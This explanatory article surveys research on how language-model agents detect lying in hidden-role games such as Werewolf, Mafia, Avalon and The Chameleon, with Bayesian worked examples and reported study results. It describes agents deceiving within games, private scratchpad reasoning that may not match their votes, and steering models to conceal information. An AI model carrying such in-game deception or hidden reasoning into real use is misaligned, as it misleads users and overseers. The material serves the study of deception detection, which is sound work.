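# How language-model agents detect deception: accumulated behavioural evidence or shallow heuristics

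## Hidden-role games and two ways to spot a liar

In a hidden-role game, or social deduction game, every player secretly belongs to one of two teams, and the players must work out who belongs to which. Members of the smaller team, the informed minority, know one another from the start, while members of the larger team, the uninformed majority, know only their own roles. The minority wins by passing for members of the majority, so lying is an expected part of play. Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon are well-known examples.

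Since 2023 researchers have set large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to play these games against one another and sometimes against people. A model that chooses its moves turn by turn is called a language-model agent. When an agent votes against a liar, it may have weighed what each player did over the whole game or reacted to a single striking event, such as the latest accusation, and the vote looks the same in both cases. The difference matters once the liar is careful, because a liar can always accuse somebody first but cannot take back a public vote.

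In an invented game of Werewolf, for example, two of the seven players are werewolves, who kill a villager each night. Each day the survivors vote one player out. On the first night the werewolves kill Anna. The next day Clara, Ella, Finn and Grace vote against Ben, while Ben and David vote against Clara. Ben leaves the game, and his card shows that he was a werewolf. On the second night the remaining werewolf kills Ella. That leaves Clara, David, Finn and Grace, and if they vote out a villager now, the werewolf wins. David speaks first and at length. He says Clara is the werewolf because she has hardly spoken all morning.

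Finn finds this convincing and votes against Clara. Grace reviews the previous day's vote. David was the only player besides Ben who voted to send Clara out instead of Ben. A werewolf had a strong reason to vote that way, and a villager could have done so only by mistake, so she votes against David. Grace may be wrong, since David could be a villager who has suspected Clara since the first day, and Clara could be a werewolf who sacrificed her partner to earn trust. But if Clara had spoken first that morning and accused David, Finn would have changed his vote and Grace would not have changed hers.

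### The rules of the games

Dimitry Davidoff invented Mafia in 1986, while he was studying psychology in Moscow. He later wrote that one of his aims was to force players to accept two kinds of error, which in this game are condemning an innocent player and sparing a guilty one. Werewolf is the same game with a different theme. *A Mind Game* (Plotkin, 2010) sets out the usual rules. At night everyone closes their eyes. The two werewolves silently agree on a victim, and the seer (a villager, called the detective in Mafia) points at one player and learns from the moderator whether that player is a werewolf. During the day the survivors talk and vote, and a majority removes a player, whose card is then shown to everyone. The villagers win when both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win when they equal the villagers in number. Many versions add a doctor, who protects one player each night.

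Living players may say anything, but nobody may show a card before dying, and the dead may not speak. A werewolf can therefore claim to be the seer and make up results. The real seer also has reasons to hide, since a seer who speaks up will probably die that night. Players can also lie about what has already happened in the game. Plotkin recalls a werewolf who listed the deaths so far but swapped the names of a player killed at night and one voted out during the day, while the dead had to listen in silence.

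No player is eliminated in Avalon. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes the five-player version, which has three Good players and two Evil players. In each of five rounds, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission (called a "quest" in other versions), and all five players vote on the proposal openly and at the same time. If a majority approves, each team member secretly plays a success or fail card, and a single fail card makes the mission fail. Everyone learns how many fail cards there were but not who played them. Good wins after three successful missions, and Evil wins after three failed missions or five rejected proposals in a row. Good players must play success cards, but Evil players can play either card, as Dized's online rules guide *The Resistance* explains, so an Evil player can let a mission succeed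 in order to look trustworthy.

A failed mission proves that at least one member of its team is Evil, and players can combine several failures to deduce more. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five players, two of them Evil. Alice and Bob fail a mission, then Carol and Dave fail another. Each pair must contain one of the two Evil players, so Eve, who went on neither mission, must be Good. Smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 missed this deduction.

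Avalon also has a Good player, Merlin, who knows who is Evil. If Good wins the missions, an Evil player called the Assassin guesses who Merlin is, and Evil wins if the guess is correct. Merlin must therefore steer the group without seeming to know too much, so a player who conceals information is not necessarily Evil. Some researchers, including Rahimirad and colleagues in their six-player games, drop the special roles to keep the task simple.

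This research also uses the games Among Us and Secret Hitler. In Among Us, a video game, crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while impostors among them sabotage and kill, and the players hold meetings to decide whom to throw out. In Secret Hitler, a board game, a liberal majority and a fascist minority elect governments that enact policies from a partly hidden hand of cards. A fascist policy may therefore come from a fascist's choice or from a bad draw.

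### How a language-model agent plays

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, generated 200 seven-player Werewolf games. At each turn, an agent received the rules and the history of events visible to its role, all in text. For example, only the agent playing the seer saw the seer's night results. The agent then had to return the next legal action, which could be a statement to the group, a vote or a night choice. They gave the agents no advice on strategy.

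Many designs let agents reason privately. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), each agent has a scratchpad that other players never see. A werewolf might write there that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager, while telling the group that Raj's hesitation looks suspicious. Researchers can read the reasons an agent writes down, but those reasons may not be what produced its vote.

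Playing a game does not alter the model itself. Its only memory of the game is the text it receives, which is either the transcript or notes made from it. If the surrounding software leaves yesterday's private reasoning out of today's input, that reasoning is gone. The way the notes work can also decide how much of the past survives. Agarwal and colleagues keep a suspicion score between 0 and 1 for each pair of players and revise it after every statement:

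new score = 0.7 × suspicion of the latest statement + 0.3 × old score

Suppose an observer's score for a player is 0.9 after a flat contradiction. If the player then makes three harmless remarks, each rated 0.1, the score drops to 0.34, then 0.17, then 0.12. An agent with the full transcript could still look up the contradiction, but one with only the score would have almost no trace of it. Keeping a running note therefore does not guarantee that old evidence keeps its weight.

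Players in text games also can't see faces or hear voices. They can judge tone only from wording, such as hedges or very firm claims, and a loud player is one who speaks early and often. In the games of Agarwal and colleagues, agents bid between 0 and 10 for a turn in the debate, and higher bids improve their chances of speaking sooner.

### Evidence accumulation and shallow heuristics

Grace judges by evidence accumulation, which means carrying a belief about each player forward and revising it with every informative event. These events are behavioural evidence, which is anything a player does or says that is more probable from one role than from another. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable it is. Behavioural evidence varies greatly in strength, and *CSP4SDG* (2025), which describes a program for identifying roles, sorts it into grades. When a night victim in Mafia turns out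 to be an innocent bystander, the program discards every combination of roles in which that player was mafia. A claim such as "X is evil" only changes how highly the remaining combinations score, and a yes vote for a player slightly favours those in which that player is good.

Behaviour is evidence of a player's role only where the roles behave differently, and deceivers can try to behave like everyone else. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) proves that in a game without detectives, the citizens can do no better than eliminate a random player each day. The mafia can follow whatever procedure the citizens adopt until it holds the majority, so even a perfect memory of past behaviour doesn't help the citizens. In this game, the two sides have comparable chances when the mafia's size is of the order of the square root of the population, which means something like 100 people in a town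 of 10,000. If there is even one detective, the mafia needs a fixed share of the whole town to have comparable chances.

In ordinary play, werewolves rarely vote exactly as villagers would, because that sometimes means helping to vote out a partner. David, if he is the werewolf, was not willing to do that. The amount of behavioural evidence therefore depends on how the deceivers play, and an agent that does no better than random guessing in some game may have had little evidence to use.

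Finn used a shallow heuristic, a rule for judging from one easily read cue without asking what each role would have done. These are the main candidates:

- Following accusations: the agent suspects whoever another player has just accused, with little regard to who the accuser is.
- Following the majority: the agent votes as most of the others have voted or seem about to vote.
- Reading tone or silence: the agent suspects players who hedge, hesitate or say little.
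- Keeping the first impression: the agent settles on a view early, and later events hardly move it.
- Presuming honesty: the agent takes statements as true, including a claim to be the seer, unless something flatly contradicts them.

Human players know cues of this kind well and know that they conflict. Plotkin observes that Werewolf players look suspicious if they accuse someone or accuse nobody, and if they agree with another player a lot or pretend to disagree. He also mentions two players who never vote against each other. An observer can notice this cue, unlike the others, only by tracking votes over several days, and werewolves have a reason to produce it. Silence is a poorer guide, because a seer who is waiting for the right moment says little for the village's sake. Agarwal and colleagues found that honest players in such roles drew suspicion when they held back.

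A heuristic can still be accurate. If the accuser is the real seer and has found a werewolf, an agent that follows the accusation is right every time. In other cases, the same rule can be worse than guessing. Suppose seven players, two of them werewolves, all accuse equally often, with villagers accusing at random and werewolves accusing only villagers. Villagers then make five in seven of the accusations, and a third of theirs hit a werewolf, so 24 per cent of all accusations are correct. Picking a player at random would find a werewolf 29 per cent of the time. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent is using a heuristic. Better evidence comes from cases in which the cue and the record conflict, as they did for Finn and Grace.

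An agent can also combine accumulated behavioural evidence with shallow heuristics. It might track votes carefully but still give too much weight to whoever spoke last. Similarly, Yang and colleagues report that larger models were better at telling werewolves from villagers based on the game history, but were still generally swayed by accusations.

### Why researchers use these games

In a hidden-role game the software assigns the roles, so a researcher can check every suspicion against the truth, which is often hard to establish outside games. Deception also arises from the rules, so nobody has to trick a model into it. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) classes Werewolf and Avalon as communication-focusing games, in which language is itself a strategy. Records of human play are also available. *CSP4SDG* draws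 on logs of 12,699 Avalon games and on 44 Mafia games with 460 participants, for which the dialogue survives.

Werewolf is a convenient test, but its players know for certain that somebody is lying, which is seldom true in ordinary work, and they accuse each other often. Yang and colleagues note that this may exaggerate how credulous models look. Models may also have read about the games beforehand. Feng and colleagues raise this risk for the classic games of game theory, and it seems at least as likely for Werewolf, since advice on spotting werewolves is easy to find online. An agent that calls a quiet player suspicious may be repeating something from its training text.

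Identifying the deceiver is also a different task from identifying a lie. A werewolf can tell the truth for most of a game, and a villager may lie to protect the seer. *CSP4SDG* marks the games in which a good player made a false claim about a role. Most studies score agents on identifying roles, and some score them on judging single statements, so their accuracy figures can't be compared directly.

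The simplest evidence on how agents judge is whether they vote out deceivers more often than random choice would. Some researchers ask agents mid-game whom they suspect. Others give a model a fixed record of a game and ask it to identify the players' roles, as *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (2023) does with the dialogue of six human players. Controlled experiments vary a single element, such as an accusation, and measure how much suspicion changes. Developers have also added belief trackers, memory or extra training to see whether detection improves. A smaller body of work studies deception among agents that are not playing a game.

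## What accumulating evidence over a game would require

To judge how well an agent accumulates evidence, it helps to know what an ideal observer would believe after the same events. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising beliefs when new evidence arrives, gives the answer. In a hidden-role game the observer applies it to complete role assignments, each of which gives every player a role. The observer starts with a probability for each possible assignment and updates all of them after every event:

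new probability = old probability × probability of the event under that assignment ÷ sum of this product over all assignments

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The observer then finds how likely a player is to be Evil by adding up the probabilities of all the assignments in which that player is Evil. Serrino and colleagues built this rule into DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon without conversation. With Merlin and the Assassin in the game, there are 60 ways to deal the roles to five players. DeepRole starts with all 60 equally probable, then calculates how likely each player's moves would have been under each one.

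The rule is easier to follow as a sum. Dividing the probability of one assignment by that of another gives the odds between them, and each event multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log odds now = log odds at the start + log likelihood ratio of event 1 + log likelihood ratio of event 2 + …

An event that is equally probable under both assignments adds zero. Old events keep their full weight, whereas they fade in the suspicion score that Agarwal and colleagues use. Each ratio has to take earlier events into account, so a second player who merely repeats an accusation may add very little.

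### Why the players cannot be judged one at a time

When the number of deceivers is fixed, evidence against one player is evidence in favour of the others, so the simpler method of keeping a separate running total for each player goes wrong. If two players are Evil, the players' probabilities of being Evil must add up to 2. Rahimirad and colleagues print a language model's answer to their puzzle about Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve, in which it gave every player a probability of 0.5. That is correct for the four who went on the failed missions, but Eve's 0.5 brings the total to 2.5 in a game with two Evil players.

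Even correct figures for single players don't show which players could be Evil together. DeepRole, the method of Serrino and colleagues, has a similar problem because it computes the likelihood of each player's moves separately. After a failed mission, this calculation can still give some probability to an assignment in which everyone on the team is Good. Each of those players, considered alone, would have played a success card, but someone must have played the fail card. DeepRole therefore has an extra step that sets the probability of such impossible assignments to zero.

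### A worked example in Avalon

In a five-player game of Avalon with two Evil players and no special roles, a Good observer faces A, B, C and D. The Evil pair could be A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D or C–D, each with probability one-sixth. Each of them belongs to three of the six pairs, so each is Evil with probability 0.5. Suppose an Evil player on a mission plays Fail with probability 0.8, independently of any partner.

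A and B go on the first mission, and one Fail appears. If both are Evil, two Fails would be more likely, and the probability of exactly one is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If only one of them is Evil, as in A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D, the probability is 0.8. If C and D are the Evil pair, it is zero, because neither was on the mission to play a Fail. The probabilities for the six pairs add up to 0.32 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.52. Dividing each by this total gives updated probabilities of 0.091 for A–B, 0.227 for each of the four mixed pairs and zero for C–D.

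A belongs to the pairs A–B, A–C and A–D, so A's probability of being Evil rises to 0.091 + 0.227 + 0.227 = 0.545, and so does B's. C belongs to A–C and B–C, so C's probability falls to 0.455, as does D's, although neither player has done anything yet. An observer who kept only these four numbers and multiplied those for C and D would get a 21 per cent chance that C and D are the Evil pair, which the Fail has just ruled out.

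A, C and the observer go on the second mission, and again one Fail appears. The observer played Success, so the Fail came from A or C. Its probability is 0.8 for A–B, A–D and B–C, which put one Evil player on the team. It is 0.32 for A–C and zero for B–D. Multiplying by the previous probabilities gives:

- A–B: 0.091 × 0.8 = 0.073
- A–C: 0.227 × 0.32 = 0.073
- A–D: 0.227 × 0.8 = 0.182
- B–C: 0.227 × 0.8 = 0.182

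These add up to 0.509. Dividing each by that total gives a probability of 0.143 each for A–B and A–C, and 0.357 each for A–D and B–C. Adding up the pairs that include each player gives 0.643 for A, 0.5 each for B and C, and 0.357 for D.

Then A accuses D. To keep the example small, suppose that A was always going to accuse one of B, C and D. A Good accuser is twice as likely to name a given Evil player as a given Good one. An Evil accuser names her partner 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picks evenly between the other two. If A's partner is B or C, A names D with probability 0.45. If A's partner is D, the probability is 0.1. If B and C are the Evil pair, A is Good and the chances of naming B, C and D are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, so the probability of naming D is 0.2. The products are now:

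- A–B: 0.143 × 0.45 = 0.064
- A–C: 0.143 × 0.45 = 0.064
- A–D: 0.357 × 0.1 = 0.036
- B–C: 0.357 × 0.2 = 0.071

The total is 0.236. D is Evil only in the pair A–D, so D's probability is 0.036 ÷ 0.236, or about 0.15.

| Probability of being Evil | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After the first mission | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| After the second mission | 0.643 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
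| After A accuses D | 0.697 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.152 |

A's accusation should count as evidence that D is Good, because by this point D can be Evil only as A's partner, and Evil players in this example rarely accuse their partners. An agent that follows accusations would instead suspect D, the player most likely to be Good.

The log-odds form gives the same result. For example, the odds between A–B and B–C start even, so their logarithm is zero. The first mission adds log(0.32 ÷ 0.8) = −0.92, the second adds log(0.8 ÷ 0.8) = 0, and the accusation adds log(0.45 ÷ 0.2) = +0.81. The total is −0.11, which means odds of 0.9 to 1 and matches the ratio of the products 0.064 and 0.071.

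The conclusion about D depends more on the assumed habits of Evil players than on how perceptive Good players are. Even if a Good accuser never accused a Good player, the probability that D is Evil would still fall to 0.22. But if Evil players accused their partners more than about 27 per cent of the time, A's accusation would raise that probability. An Evil team that knew the observer's reasoning would have a motive to accuse its own members that often.

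### What the observer had to do

The observer had to remember the first mission when the accusation came. Without it, the observer could not rule out that C and D were both Evil, and the same accusation would leave D's probability of being Evil at 0.38 instead of 0.15. A language-model agent can make this error even with the full transcript if it gives the first mission no weight.

The observer also needed to know what each role would do. This example supplied the figures of 0.8 and 10 per cent, but a real player has to estimate them. Rahimirad and colleagues trained a small neural network for this purpose on more than 100,000 recorded games, though they report that 2,500 to 5,000 would have been enough. A language model has to rely on what it learned from text about such games, or use theory of mind to work out what an Evil player would want.

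The observer must also consider the source of a statement. Source discounting normally means giving a statement less weight when its speaker may be lying. This can weaken A's accusation against D, but it can't turn the accusation into evidence that D is Good. To make that inference, the observer has to ask why A, if Evil, would have picked D. The program in *CSP4SDG* counts the claim "X is evil" against X, whoever is speaking, and doesn't consider why the speaker picked X.

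An agent needs to account for the fixed number of Evil players when it chooses a team as well as when it estimates who is Evil. Two missions have failed, and a third failure would give Evil the game. If the next mission takes two players, the observer should go with D. If it takes three, the observer should go with A and D, even though A is individually the most likely to be Evil. A and D are both Good if the Evil pair is B–C, which has a probability of 0.30. B and D are both Good only if the pair is A–C, and C and D only if it is A–B, each of which has a probability of 0.27. An agent that ranked the players one by one would leave A out.

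Finally, the agent has to act on its beliefs. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, tracked role probabilities for nine-player Werewolf outside the language model. In one version, each update depended on the direction of the evidence, its basic weight and the credibility of its source. The agents' actions agreed with the tracked beliefs only about 21 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, since an agent can pick up something in the conversation that the tracker missed, and a werewolf may act against its beliefs to mislead others. Still, the low agreement makes a vote weak evidence of what an agent has inferred.

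### Tests that separate accumulation from heuristics

The Bayesian model predicts how beliefs should respond when a researcher changes the record of a game. An agent that accumulates evidence should show the following:

- Its accuracy rises with the number of informative events and not with mere length. Twenty rounds of small talk that any role might produce should leave its beliefs where they were.
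- Deleting informative events hurts its accuracy more than deleting chatter. In the Avalon example, removing the first mission moves D from 0.15 to 0.38, while removing a greeting should change nothing.
- Reordering independent events changes little. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the observer should reach the same beliefs if the A–C mission comes first. An agent that follows the latest accusation will change its answer when another accusation comes last.
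- Its updates depend on the speaker. If B had accused D instead of A, with the same assumptions about accusers, D would have stayed at 0.36.
- Its stated probabilities are calibrated. Of all the players to whom it gives a 0.64 chance of being Evil, about 64 per cent should turn out to be Evil.

None of these tests is decisive alone. Reordering is a valid test only when the events are independent given the roles. If A accused D in reply to an accusation from D, swapping the two statements changes what they mean. An agent can also be calibrated without learning anything, because one that assigned 0.5 to every player in the example would be perfectly calibrated over many games. Researchers therefore also need to check that an agent's beliefs about Good and Evil players diverge.

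An agent that simply counts the failed missions each player has been on can also pass several of the tests. In the Avalon example, it counts two for A, one each for B and C, and none for D, and its ranking matches the Bayesian observer's at every stage. The counts retain past events and are unaffected by chatter or the order of events. To distinguish the tally from the Bayesian observer, a researcher could change the first mission so that it shows two Fails. A and B must then be the Evil pair, and C is certainly Good, but if the next mission, with A, C and the observer, also fails, the tally still gives B and C one each.

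### When chance is the best anyone can do

The chance level varies with the task. A Good player in the example who picks a suspect at random is right half the time, while an outsider choosing among all five players is right 40 per cent of the time. In *CSP4SDG*, the task is to identify each player's exact role, and the random baseline for an outside observer is 27 per cent in six-player Avalon but 68 per cent in the paper's Mafia games, where most players are bystanders.

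An agent may also score at chance because the deceivers behave exactly as honest players would. Each likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the observer's beliefs do not change, however much the players talk.

The citizens are in this position in Braverman and colleagues' version of Mafia without detectives, where they choose whom to eliminate by lottery. All players simultaneously announce a random number, and the remainder after dividing the sum by the number of players determines who is eliminated. The result is random as long as at least one player picks their number at random. The mafia also takes part and votes for whoever is selected, even one of its own. In simulations, the mafia had an even chance of winning when its size was about 0.64 times the square root of the population, or 64 people in a town of 10,000. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proves a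 more general conjecture from the same work, which covers games where the uninformed group acts in only some fraction of the rounds.

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example of how to break the limit. Two Good players and one Evil player talk and then elect a winner. Good wins if a majority elects a Good player. The Evil player can talk just as a Good one would, so the others learn nothing, and Good wins at most two-thirds of the time. Now suppose the two Good role cards carry different marks, a circle and a square, and everyone announces a mark. The Evil player must either claim the same mark as a Good player or fail to give a valid one. If two players claim a circle, the group elects the one who claimed a square, and Good always wins. The marks by themselves reveal nothing about roles, but they give the Good players related private facts that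 the Evil player can't match.

Perfect imitation also requires deceivers to know how honest players will behave. Carminati and colleagues point out that if Evil had to fix its strategy first, the Good players could agree on a long password that Evil didn't know and expose anyone who failed to give it. Their analysis therefore lets Evil see Good's strategy before choosing its own. This is a cautious assumption, since real deceivers will often know less about how honest players will behave.

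A detective is another source of private facts. Braverman and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the detective's most useful discoveries are innocent citizens. In a large town, the detective will probably die after checking about half of the mafia, leaving the citizens to face the other half. In their strategy, the detective instead sends the known innocents an encrypted list of one another and then asks to be eliminated. The detective's death reveals the role, which proves the list is genuine. The innocents on the list can then coordinate their votes, much as the mafia does at night.

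*How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) works out optimal play for a game with one mafioso and one detective. Every player sends an anonymous message, either as a villager or as the detective. If the mafioso claims to be the detective, there are two claimants and everyone else must be an honest villager. The villagers eliminate one claimant at random and, if they chose wrongly, eliminate the other the next day. With at least five players, this guarantees a win. If the mafioso poses as a villager, the only detective message is genuine, and the villagers can follow its encrypted instructions without learning who sent it. By Brand's approximations, a lone mafioso among 101 players wins about 1 per cent of games, compared with about 12 per cent without a detective. The argument fails with two mafiosi, because one can pose as a villager and the other as the detective, and nobody has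 yet proved the best strategy for that case.

Avalon differs again, because its Evil players have to sabotage missions to win and so can't imitate Good players throughout. Carminati and colleagues calculated how often a perfect Good team would win if Evil knew its strategy and played the best reply. Without special roles, it would win 30 per cent of five-player games and a third of six-player games. With Merlin, the figures rise to 67 and 75 per cent. Guessing the Good team's members at the start of a five-player game would succeed only one time in ten, so the missions provide considerable evidence. But a Good team that wins 30 per cent of games could still be playing perfectly if the Evil team is too. The calculation assumes Good players can exchange coded messages, which ordinary conversation doesn't allow.

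### The Chameleon game

In most hidden-role games the deceivers know more than everyone else, but in the word game The Chameleon the deceiver knows less. All players see a list of possible words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which of them is the secret. Nobody else knows who the chameleon is, so after each player in turn has said one word, they vote on who it is. The chameleon wins if it escapes the vote or if it is caught but guesses the secret word. The honest players therefore have to show one another that they know the secret without giving it away.

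Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu analyse this trade-off mathematically in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025). They assume that the honest players agree on a strategy in advance and that the chameleon knows it. With N players and K possible words, the honest players can say nothing informative and always vote for the first player. They catch the chameleon with probability 1/N, and it then guesses the word wrongly with probability (K − 1)/K. With four players and 16 words, the honest players therefore win with probability 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23 per cent.

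Suppose instead that the honest players' words depend slightly on the secret. Karabag and colleagues measure the dependence by α, the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the response distributions for any two secret words. They prove that the chameleon can hold the honest players' chance of winning to at most:

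1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √((K − 1)α/K)

As α approaches zero, the honest players' words carry less information about the secret and the chameleon can imitate them better, so the limit approaches 1/N. With four players, 16 words and α = 0.01, the limit is about 27 per cent.

Very revealing words also fail, because they let the chameleon work out the secret. If every secret word produces clearly different responses, the honest players' chance of winning falls exponentially as the number of players grows. This second bound is loose for small groups. With four players and 16 words, it places no limit on that chance until the response distributions are about 70 per cent of the way to having no overlap.

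A strategy between the two extremes does better. Each honest player shortens the list of possible words by the same number, keeping the secret word on it. The chameleon also has to shorten the list, and if it removes the secret, the honest players notice at once. This gives them evidence of a player's role, because the chameleon is more likely than an honest player to remove the secret. With four players and 15 words, the honest players win at least 33 per cent of games, compared with 23 per cent if they say nothing.

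Karabag and colleagues then had language models play four-player games with 16 words, 100 games for each pairing. When all four players used the same model, the honest players caught the chameleon in 38 to 66 per cent of games, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance. GPT-5's honest players caught the chameleon in 64 per cent of games but won none, because the chameleon guessed the secret word each time it was caught. A group can therefore detect a deceiver far more often than chance and still win less often than a group that ignores all the evidence.

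The result also depended on who was deceiving. Llama 3.1 70B identified a GPT-5 chameleon in 29 per cent of games and Qwen3 32B in 23 per cent, and with only 100 games neither figure is distinguishable from chance. Against chameleons played by their own model, the two had identified 44 and 38 per cent. The identification rate can't show whether GPT-5 left less evidence or the weaker models failed to use the evidence it left. As the number of players rose from three to eight, Llama's identification rate fell from 68 to 27 per cent, but chance fell from 33 to 12.5 per cent, so Llama stayed at roughly twice the chance level.

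One of the experiments comes close to the deletion test. Karabag and colleagues gave a GPT-4.1 chameleon different subsets of the honest players' words and asked it to guess the secret. It guessed correctly about 85 per cent of the time from the first honest word alone, and about 95 per cent of the time from all of them. Accuracy dropped when they replaced the first word with a later player's. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on order, because later players had heard the earlier words and could be vaguer.

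They also made two models more secretive by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations while they chose a word. With Llama, caught chameleons guessed the secret 48 per cent of the time, down from 86, but the honest players caught the chameleon in only 21 per cent of games, down from 44. With Qwen3, caught chameleons guessed the secret 56 per cent of the time, down from 71, and the honest players caught the chameleon about as often as before. The honest players won more games with both models, but still only 11 per cent with Llama and 18 per cent with Qwen3. Llama's drop in detection is consistent with the mathematics, since honest players who hide the secret from the chameleon also hide it from each other.

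## Votes and wins compared with chance

An agent that cannot detect deception should vote against deceivers about as often as a player who picks at random. In Werewolf, the larger models of two families clearly beat that rate, which contradicts the claim that language models stay at chance level however large they are. Some models do vote at chance in some games, and a few do worse, but no study discussed here finds any model family voting at chance at every size and in every game.

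### Calculating chance and its margin of error

The chance level for a single vote is the number of deceivers still in the game divided by the number of players the voter may choose. In a six-player game of Werewolf with two werewolves, if nobody dies on the first night, each villager chooses among five others, two of whom are werewolves, so chance is 40 per cent. If the village then votes out one werewolf and the other kills a villager, each surviving villager chooses among three others, one of whom is a werewolf, so chance is 33 per cent. The right comparison for a set of votes is the average of their chance levels.

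A sample of votes also has a margin of error. If each of n independent votes is right with probability p, the standard error of the observed share of correct votes is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95 per cent of samples fall within two standard errors of p. For 100 votes and a probability of 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 points, so the margin is about 10 points either way. An agent that is right 58 per cent of the time can score 50 per cent in such a sample. A margin of 5 points requires about 400 votes, and a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400.

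Votes in the same game are rarely independent, since the villagers hear the same debate and may copy one another. If four villagers always voted alike, 108 votes from 27 games would contain no more information than 27 votes. At a chance level of 40 per cent, the margin of error would then be 18 points instead of 9. Published margins that treat every vote as independent are therefore likely to be too narrow.

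### Mini-Mafia

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The game has one night, when the mafioso kills a villager and the detective investigates the mafioso and learns their role. The three survivors then hold two rounds of discussion, speaking in random order with at most 200 characters per message, and vote without seeing each other's choices. An accused mafioso almost always accuses the detective in return, so the remaining villager usually decides the game. A villager who guesses between the two is right half the time.

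Costa and Vicente tested ten models, none released later than August 2025. The most accurate villager was Grok 3 Mini, a small model that xAI released in early 2025, at 85.7 per cent. The least accurate was Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, at 50.6 per cent, the accuracy that random voting would produce.

Sonnet's results varied widely around its average. Costa and Vicente also list results for five fixed pairings, in which another model played both the mafioso and the detective for 100 games. With Sonnet as the villager, the town won 70 games when GPT-5 Mini played the other two roles, but only 44 when Grok 3 Mini did and 42 when Mistral 7B did. Even with a margin of error of 10 points, 70 wins is well above chance. Over all five pairings, the town still won far fewer games with Sonnet as villager (54 per cent) than with Grok (84 per cent).

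These are wins for the town, which are not quite the same as correct votes. In one game that Costa and Vicente print, the villager wrongly voted against the detective, but the three votes fell on three different players and a random tie-break eliminated the mafioso.

Model size doesn't explain the ranking. By the same count, the town won 72 per cent of games with Claude Opus 4.1 as villager and 71 per cent with DeepSeek V3.1, both large models from August 2025. With three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters it won between 56 and 58 per cent, which is more than with Sonnet. It also won only 58 per cent with GPT-5 Mini. Costa and Vicente list that model as running with minimal reasoning effort in the fixed pairings, so its result may be a poor guide to what it can do when it reasons at length.

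In two transcripts, Sonnet wrongly votes against the detective. In one, the detective announces in her first message that she has investigated Bob and that he is the mafioso. Sonnet, playing the villager, asks why she chose Bob, remarks that his reply seems defensive and writes that it is leaning toward believing her, but then votes against her. In the other game, Mistral 7B plays a detective called Charlie, who says that he suspects Bob but never reveals that he is the detective and has already investigated Bob. Charlie also refers to himself in the third person at one point, which Sonnet calls strange before voting against him. A small model could make that slip in any role, so it was poor evidence of guilt. Costa and Vicente chose these games as illustrations, the second partly because it was funny, so the games don't show how often such errors occur.

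#### The statistical model

Costa and Vicente describe the outcome with one equation:

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

Here p is the probability that the mafioso wins, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The number m measures how well the mafioso's model deceives, d measures how well the detective's model gets its information across, and v measures how sensitive the villager's model is to the difference between m and d. If m − d is −1, the detective has the advantage, and the mafioso wins 27 per cent of games against a villager with v = 1 and 5 per cent against one with v = 3. If v is zero, the mafioso wins half the games, whatever the values of m and d.

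In the equation, a villager with a high v responds more to the stronger case, which is not quite the same as being good at spotting lies. Responding to the stronger case helps the town because the detective usually has it. If the mafioso is more convincing, m − d is positive, and a more sensitive villager loses more often. Some detectives barely make a case. Llama 3.1 8B kept its role hidden throughout 70 per cent of its games as detective, while GPT-5 Mini nearly always revealed its role in the first round.

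Ten models require 30 of these numbers. Costa and Vicente estimated them from 14,000 games, covering 140 of the 1,000 possible ways to assign ten models to three roles. To test the equation, they fitted it to 112 of these combinations, predicted the win rates in the other 28, and repeated this until they had predicted all 140. The mean squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for always predicting 50 per cent. The equation was least accurate where it predicted an easy win for the mafioso. In every combination the same model played at least two of the three roles, so nobody has checked the predictions for three different models.

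Speaking order mattered too. Detectives won 72 per cent of games when they spoke last, compared with 65 per cent overall, and mafiosi won 41 per cent, compared with 35 per cent overall. Villagers who follow the latest accusation would produce this pattern. But the last speaker can also answer everything the others have said, so some of the advantage may be legitimate.

Mini-Mafia has only one day, so the villager has no earlier votes or missions to remember. The game tests whom a model believes when two players contradict each other, but it can't show whether the model would carry evidence from one day to the next.

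### Six games and ten models

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) scored votes in six hidden-role games, some lasting several rounds. The oldest models in its tournament date from 2024 and the newest, GPT-5 Mini, from August 2025, so the results don't cover the leading models of 2026. In each game, one model played all the majority players and a different model played all the minority players. Every model played 54 games of each kind, half on each side.

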